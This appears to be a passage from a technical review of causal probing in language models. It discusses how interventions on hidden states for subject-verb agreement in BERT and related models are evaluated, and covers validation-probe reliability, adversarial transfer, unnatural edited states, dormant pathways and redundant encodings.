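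If the random numbers follow a Gumbel distribution, this procedure picks words with exactly the model's usual probabilities. The researcher can reuse the same random numbers after an edit. Suppose the scores for "locks" and "lock" are 2.0 and 1.5, and the random numbers are 0.3 and 0.5. The totals are 2.3 and 2.0, so the model writes "locks". An edit that lowers the score for "locks" by 0.1 doesn't change the choice. With new random numbers, "lock" might have won by chance, and the edit would have seemed to cause the change.

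For a text that already exists, the method draws random numbers that could have produced it and runs the edited model with them. This estimates how that text would have read if the edited model had written it. The estimate depends on the choice of Gumbel noise, since other ways of generating the same probabilities can give different counterfactuals.

Ravfogel and colleagues had models continue the openings of 500 Wikipedia sentences. These had little to do with the edits under test, so a precise edit should have left the continuations almost unchanged. MEMIT, which changes a fact by altering the model's weights, was the most precise method. When it was used to make models place the Louvre in Rome and koalas in New Zealand, the continuations changed by about 10 to 15 percent in edit distance. Steering and instruction tuning caused larger changes. Edit distance can overstate the initial change,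 though, because one different word affects every word after it.

The same MEMIT edit, which had the fewest side effects, was incomplete when tested on 75 sentences about the Louvre. It changed the museum's location to Rome in only 54.6 percent of them and left it in Paris in the rest. Some of the counterfactuals also changed other details, such as the museum's founder and founding date.

None of these edits is one of the six probe-based methods, but the same procedure would work for those methods too. It could find damage to properties that nobody had labeled, which selectivity can't detect.

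### Newer benchmarks

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) also use interchange interventions in *MIB*. They choose source inputs so that changing different variables leads to different answers. In a multiple-choice question, for instance, the edited model's answer can show whether the edit changed the position of the correct option or its letter. DAS did best overall, but the baselines in *MIB* include no probe-guided edits like those in the five-model study. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that nonlinear methods brought substantial improvements in a later competition based on this benchmark. That fits the advantage of nonlinear edits in the five-model study, but the methods in the competition learned from the model's behavior rather than from a property probe.

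*SAEBench* (2025) adapts RAVEL to sparse autoencoders and still takes the arithmetic mean of Cause and Isolation, as does *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026). SAEBench also includes tests that use probes. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) explains that one checks whether removing a few features stops a probe from relying on a misleading correlation, and another checks whether features affect the probe for one concept separately from the others. SAEBench therefore comes close to combining RAVEL's measures with probe-based ones, but the two kinds of test use different edits and data.

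### No direct comparison of the two yardsticks

None of these studies scored the same edits with both validation probes and real counterfactuals. Canby and colleagues didn't test their edits on RAVEL, and Huang and colleagues didn't measure completeness or selectivity. Both groups used RLACE's directions, but Canby and colleagues deleted them, while Huang and colleagues copied values along them, in different models and for different properties.

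It is therefore unknown whether a higher reliability score means the edited model behaves more like a model given the real counterfactual. This matters most when choosing the strength of an edit, because the gradient methods affected BERT's verb predictions most at strengths above the most reliable one. Comparing the results with the model's predictions for real plural sentences could show whether those stronger edits were more accurate or went too far.

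Agreement sentences would make this comparison fairly easy. A researcher could edit the model's state for "the boy with the keys", run the unedited model on "the boys with the keys", and compare the verb probabilities and the validation probes' readings. Completeness could then be measured against the probes' readings on the real plural sentence, which is a more natural goal than complete certainty. If the probes' readings matched but the verb probabilities didn't, the probes would be missing something the model uses. CausalGym already has suitable sentence pairs.

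## What a validation probe can and cannot detect

Nobody has compared reliability scores with a model's behavior on real counterfactual sentences, so the scores can be trusted only as much as the validation probes that produce them. Those probes are trained on ordinary hidden states but applied to edited ones, which may differ from anything in their training data.

### Accuracy and the repeat with linear probes

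In BERT's final layer, Canby and colleagues' validation probes predicted the subject's grammatical number with 99.4 percent accuracy, but the second noun's with only 88.4 percent. In earlier layers, the lowest accuracies were 89.7 percent for the subject and 87.3 percent for the second noun.

Low probe accuracy would make the completeness and selectivity scores worthless, but high accuracy isn't enough to make them right. Accuracy describes how the probes do on ordinary states, while completeness depends on how they do on edited ones. Completeness also depends on the size of the probabilities, which accuracy ignores. A probe that always gives the right value a probability of 0.6 is perfectly accurate, and so is one that always gives it 0.99. But an edit that exactly reproduced the state of a real plural sentence would have a completeness of 0.6 with the first probe and 0.99 with the second.

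Canby and colleagues also repeated the measurements on BERT and Pythia-160M with linear validation probes. The methods ranked in nearly the same order as before in each layer, but AlterRep's lead over the gradient methods in BERT's last layers shrank. In BERT's final layer, the gradient methods' scores hardly changed, AlterRep's selectivity fell, and the two removal methods gained completeness but lost selectivity.

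AlterRep's selectivity on BERT is lower when measured with a linear probe than with a multilayer one. Canby and colleagues had expected this, because a multilayer probe can use nonlinear traces that a linear edit leaves intact, and a linear probe can't. Part of AlterRep's high selectivity on BERT therefore depends on the choice of probe. If BERT itself extracts the second noun's grammatical number linearly, the linear probe's lower score is the more relevant one.

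Repeating the evaluation with a second kind of validation probe makes it unlikely that the ranking comes from the probe's architecture. The repeat can't reveal a weakness that both kinds of probe share, and both were trained only on ordinary states.

### Subjects with no number

After a perfect removal edit, the representation encodes the subject as neither singular nor plural. The training sentences include no such subject, so a probe never learns what to predict for one. Canby and colleagues gave this explanation, at a time when they had tested only BERT, for why INLP scored far below AlterRep with the same classifiers.

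This explanation doesn't hold in general, because INLP later succeeded on Pythia-1.4B, where the probe must have given fairly even readings for states unlike any it had trained on. At most, some probes give an even reading when the number has been removed and others don't.

BERT's validation probe could still be unreliable, but it would have to be more biased than its training data to explain why INLP's completeness on BERT was only 0.33. If INLP had removed the information perfectly and the probe fell back on the 70/30 split between singular and plural subjects, completeness would be 0.60. A score of 0.33 would require a stronger bias, such as giving singular a probability of 0.83 when the probe had no information about number.

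The researcher could test this with the existing edited states by averaging the probe's readings separately for subjects that were singular before the edit and subjects that were plural. If both groups average 0.83 singular, INLP removed grammatical number and the probe has a bad default. If the plural group averages 0.83 plural, the states still encode grammatical number.

English also has sentences that come close to having no number. In "The sheep by the gate [MASK] the grass", nothing shows whether there is one sheep or several. A validation probe that gave fairly even readings for such sentences would be easier to trust after a removal edit. (The test isn't perfect, because the model may settle on a number anyway, and the probe should then report it.)

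### Edits as adversarial attacks

Researchers first used the gradient methods to fool image classifiers, and an attack on one classifier often works on another trained on similar data. A gradient edit could therefore change what both the interventional and validation probes predict while the model still treats the subject as singular.

Suppose a linear probe gives a weight of 1 to the hidden-state dimension that stores the subject's grammatical number, and a weight of 0.01 to each of 700 other dimensions that are weakly correlated with this property but that the model ignores. With ε = 0.112, FGSM moves the probe's score by 0.112 through the first dimension and by 0.784 through the other 700. A validation probe that had learned the same small weights would respond in the same way, even though the intervention had barely changed anything the model uses.

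Whether an attack transfers from one network to another depends on what the two have in common. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. Attacks on the image worked almost as well on classifiers that weren't used to design them. Attacks on a hidden layer mostly failed on other classifiers because each network arranges its hidden states differently. In a simplified mathematical model, the second network's hidden states are a random rotation of the first's, and the attack is typically about √(2/(πH)) times as strong on the second network, where H is the number of dimensions. For 768 dimensions, that is about 3 percent.

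Causal probing edits hidden states, and the interventional and validation probes read those states from the same layer of the same model, with no rotation between them. The two probes are like two image classifiers that take the same images as input, so attacks on one may well transfer to the other. The language model's later layers also read the hidden state, but they learned a different task, so an attack on a probe may affect them less.

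The results on BERT partly fit this, since the probes seem to respond to smaller gradient edits than BERT's choice of verb does. But larger edits made BERT choose the wrong verb almost every time, so their effect wasn't limited to the probes.

Attacks on an interventional probe don't always transfer well to a held-out validation probe. On the Wikipedia agreement sentences in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, FGSM and PGD had much lower completeness than HDMI, though a poor choice of ε may explain some of the gap. HDMI doesn't use an interventional probe, so an intervention can achieve high completeness without attacking a probe similar to the validation probe.

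Adversarial training, the usual defense against such attacks, would be a mistake here. It trains a classifier on attacked examples with their original labels, so the validation probe would learn to predict the old value even after a successful edit. A better check is to keep only the part of each edit that lies along the directions in which ordinary hidden states vary most. If completeness then drops sharply, the high score depended on changes that real sentences hardly ever produce.

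### States that no sentence produces

Methods that don't use gradients can also produce unnatural states. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, examined three common interventions: adding the average difference between two classes, rebuilding states with a sparse autoencoder, and a version of DAS. In each case, the edited states differed from natural ones by more than the baseline variation among natural states.

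*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) goes further and shows that when a researcher adds a random vector to a model's hidden states, almost certainly no prompt could produce the resulting state. But requiring that some prompt could produce the state is a very strict standard, since even a tiny rounding error would usually make a state fail it. How far the state is from natural states and how the rest of the model responds to it matter more.

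Grant and colleagues call a deviation harmless if it doesn't affect the later computation. For example, if a model uses only the sign of the number that stores singular or plural, an edit that sets the number to −2 has the same effect as one that sets it to −4. They call a deviation "pernicious" if it activates a pathway that natural states don't activate, or if it changes the model's behavior in contexts that the researcher didn't test.

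One example is a small circuit with three hidden units that assigns a state to class A if any unit is active. No natural state activates the third unit. Adding the average difference between the classes to the two class-B states makes the circuit assign both to class A, but one of them now activates only the third unit. Its prediction changes as intended, but through a route that the circuit never uses for real inputs.

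A validation probe could easily miss this. The natural states in the example are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for class B. A linear probe can separate the two classes perfectly by adding the first two numbers and subtracting 0.5. This probe gives the edited state, (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), the same score as the natural class-A states.

One proposed safeguard is to move an edited state to the nearest point between natural states of the intended class. In the example, this undoes the change of class, which the safeguard's proponents take as proof that the edited state's deviation from natural states caused the change. But the nearest point is the average of the two class-A states, and the circuit doesn't assign that average to class A either. A point between natural states can be unnatural too, so losing the change of class after the move doesn't prove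 that the deviation caused it.

The deviation can also have delayed effects. When Grant and colleagues add a context input to the circuit, the edited state switches to a third class once that input passes 0.75, while natural states can't switch when it is below 1. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how far edited states deviate and trying the same edit in different contexts. For agreement, that could mean checking an edit with several verbs and sentence types.

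Later layers may also undo an edit. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) reports that natural states lie in separate basins, regions that attract nearby states as they pass through the layers. It presents the hypothesis that successive layers push a perturbed state back into a natural basin. If so, a probe at the edited layer could detect a complete change that mostly disappears before the model predicts a word. Running the edited state forward and applying validation probes at each later layer would show whether the change lasts.

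The risk probably grows with the strength of the edit. *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes in its theory that stronger steering moves states further from natural ones, and that the rest of the model decodes them less reliably. The original AlterRep experiments fit this assumption, because errors in control sentences rose at the highest values of α.

Researchers can also try to keep edits closer to natural states. When Grant and colleagues trained DAS on a Llama-based model with 7 billion parameters, they penalized edited states for their distance from natural states with the intended values. A small penalty reduced the deviation without lowering accuracy. In experiments with artificial data, edits that deviated more tended to work less well on classes outside their training data.

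Another option is the model in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026), which learns what natural hidden states look like and can keep steered states close to them. If such a model moved an edited state closer to natural ones and the validation probe still classified it as "plural", the result would be more convincing. If the classification went back to "singular", it would be unclear whether the original edit was an artifact or the correction had erased a real change.

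### The dispute over dormant pathways

An older dispute concerns edits that seem to work because they activate a pathway that is normally dormant in the model. Suppose the first coordinate of a hidden state tracks whether the subject is singular or plural but has no effect on the verb, while the second would affect the verb but is 0 for every real sentence. Singular is (1, 0) and plural is (−1, 0). Copying the value along the diagonal direction (1, 1) from the plural state into the singular one gives (0, −1). The verb changes because the edit turns part of the difference in the first coordinate into a change in the second. Copying the whole plural state would leave the second coordinate at 0 and have no effect on the verb.

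Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found a direction of this kind in a language model and called the result an interpretability illusion. Later computation couldn't use the part of the direction that best distinguished the two kinds of prompt, and a much less informative part caused the effect. Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the label, arguing that such an effect can be evidence of real causal structure in the model.

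Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, offer a way to measure it, though they don't settle what to call it. They copy the whole hidden state from one input into another and use the effect on the output as a reference, since this step involves no training. To a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part's effect can exceed the whole's only if the rest pushes the output in the opposite direction.

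In Tanyel and Ayvaz's running example, the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B completes movie reviews. Copying one DAS direction in the last hidden state moved the answer about three times as far as switching the entire input did, so the rest of the state must move it in the opposite direction by about twice the effect of the input switch. Across many tasks, most of the excess disappeared when they trained DAS to match the effect of the whole state rather than to make the effect as large as possible.

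These experiments don't cover the six methods in the five-model study. Training an interventional probe doesn't involve the model's output, so it doesn't push the probe toward dormant pathways. But edits that overshoot a real plural state do score higher on completeness.

A researcher could check this with whole-state copying, by copying the final state for "the boys with the keys" into the sentence about one boy and recording how much the verb probabilities change. If an AlterRep or FGSM edit changes them more, the edit has an effect beyond that of a plural subject.

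### Two copies of one property

Even an edit that stays close to natural states can change information that the model doesn't use. Suppose a model stores the subject's number twice but uses only the second copy. Its state for the boy and his keys is (2, 2, −2). If both probes learned to read the first copy, an edit produces (−2, 2, −2). With the same logistic curve as before, completeness is 0.88, but the model still predicts "locks". A researcher would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the subject's number.

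Measured completeness can also be too low. If the edit changes only the second copy and the validation probe reads only the first, completeness is 0.12 even though the edit changed exactly what the model uses.

In *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022) looked for such copies in BERT's fourth layer. They split the 768 numbers in each hidden state into two halves and estimated how much each half reveals about a word's depth in the sentence's grammatical tree. The table gives the estimates in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

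| Version of BERT | First half | Second half | Whole state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| Trained to answer questions | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.8 |

The whole state contains hardly more information than the second half alone. If the halves held separate information, it would contain as much as both together, so most of the information is present in both. The exact overlap is uncertain because the estimates are lower bounds, and the estimates are for tree depth, not the subject's number.

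Tucker and colleagues trained probes with dropout to reach every copy of the information. Dropout hides a random selection of the 768 numbers from the probe in each round of training, so the probe can't rely on one copy. The researchers then switched dropout off and used the probes to guide gradient edits.

One set of test sentences had two possible structures, as in "The man saw the girl and the dog [MASK] tall". If the man saw both the girl and the dog, BERT should prefer a plural verb, and if "the dog" starts a new clause, it should prefer "was". Edits guided by ordinary tree-depth probes had little or no effect on the original BERT. Edits guided by probes with 40 percent dropout had a much larger effect.

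An earlier study had found no sign that the question-answering version of the model used grammatical structure, but edits with dropout probes changed its answers in the expected direction. The dropout probes were slightly worse at parsing, so the larger effects didn't come from more accurate probes. The same kind of edit also improved the model's answers to difficult questions when it supplied the correct structure, which random damage would be unlikely to do.

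The method found no effect in two versions of BERT that classify whether one sentence follows from another, where the edits never shifted more than 1 percent of the probability. These models may not use grammatical structure in the test sentences, or the edits may have failed to reveal that they do.

Tucker and colleagues applied dropout to the interventional probe, but it would also help the validation probe. In the example with two copies, a validation probe that weighted both equally would give each value a probability of 0.50 after the half-finished edit, and completeness would drop from 0.88 to 0.50. Canby and colleagues chose their probes' depth, layer size and learning rate by search, and dropout would be easy to add. Separate validation probes could also be trained on different parts of the hidden state. If one predicts "plural" after an edit and another still predicts "singular",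 a copy of the old value remains.

An untouched copy of subject number is less of a worry in BERT's final layer. The strongest counterfactual edits made BERT choose the wrong verb almost every time, so they must have changed the information it was using. Researchers can't draw this inference when they don't know beforehand whether the model uses the property.

### Damage to properties that nobody measures

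In Canby and colleagues' experiments, selectivity depends only on the noun immediately before the gap, and about 83 percent of the test sentences have no noun there. In "the boy with the keys to the shed [MASK] the door", that noun is "shed", so an edit that made "keys" singular would not lower selectivity.

An edit could also disturb the verb's tense or meaning. If BERT came to prefer "opens" to "locks", neither the selectivity score nor the agreement test would detect this, because the agreement test compares only "locks" and "lock". One check that needs no new labels is to compare the total probability of "locks" and "lock" before and after the edit. A large drop would show that the edit had changed more than number.

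Researchers could also measure several non-target properties in each experiment, especially ones correlated with the target in ordinary text, since a tilted probe is most likely to damage those. Reporting the lowest selectivity alongside the average would reveal when one property is badly damaged, even if the average is high.

As Canby and colleagues point out, the formulas in their framework apply to any language model or task. But the scores in the five-model study all come from subject-verb agreement, where the property has two values, clear labels and a known effect on the next word. For a property such as sentiment, people may disagree about the labels, and it is harder to list everything an edit should leave alone, so a high selectivity score would rule out a smaller share of the possible damage.
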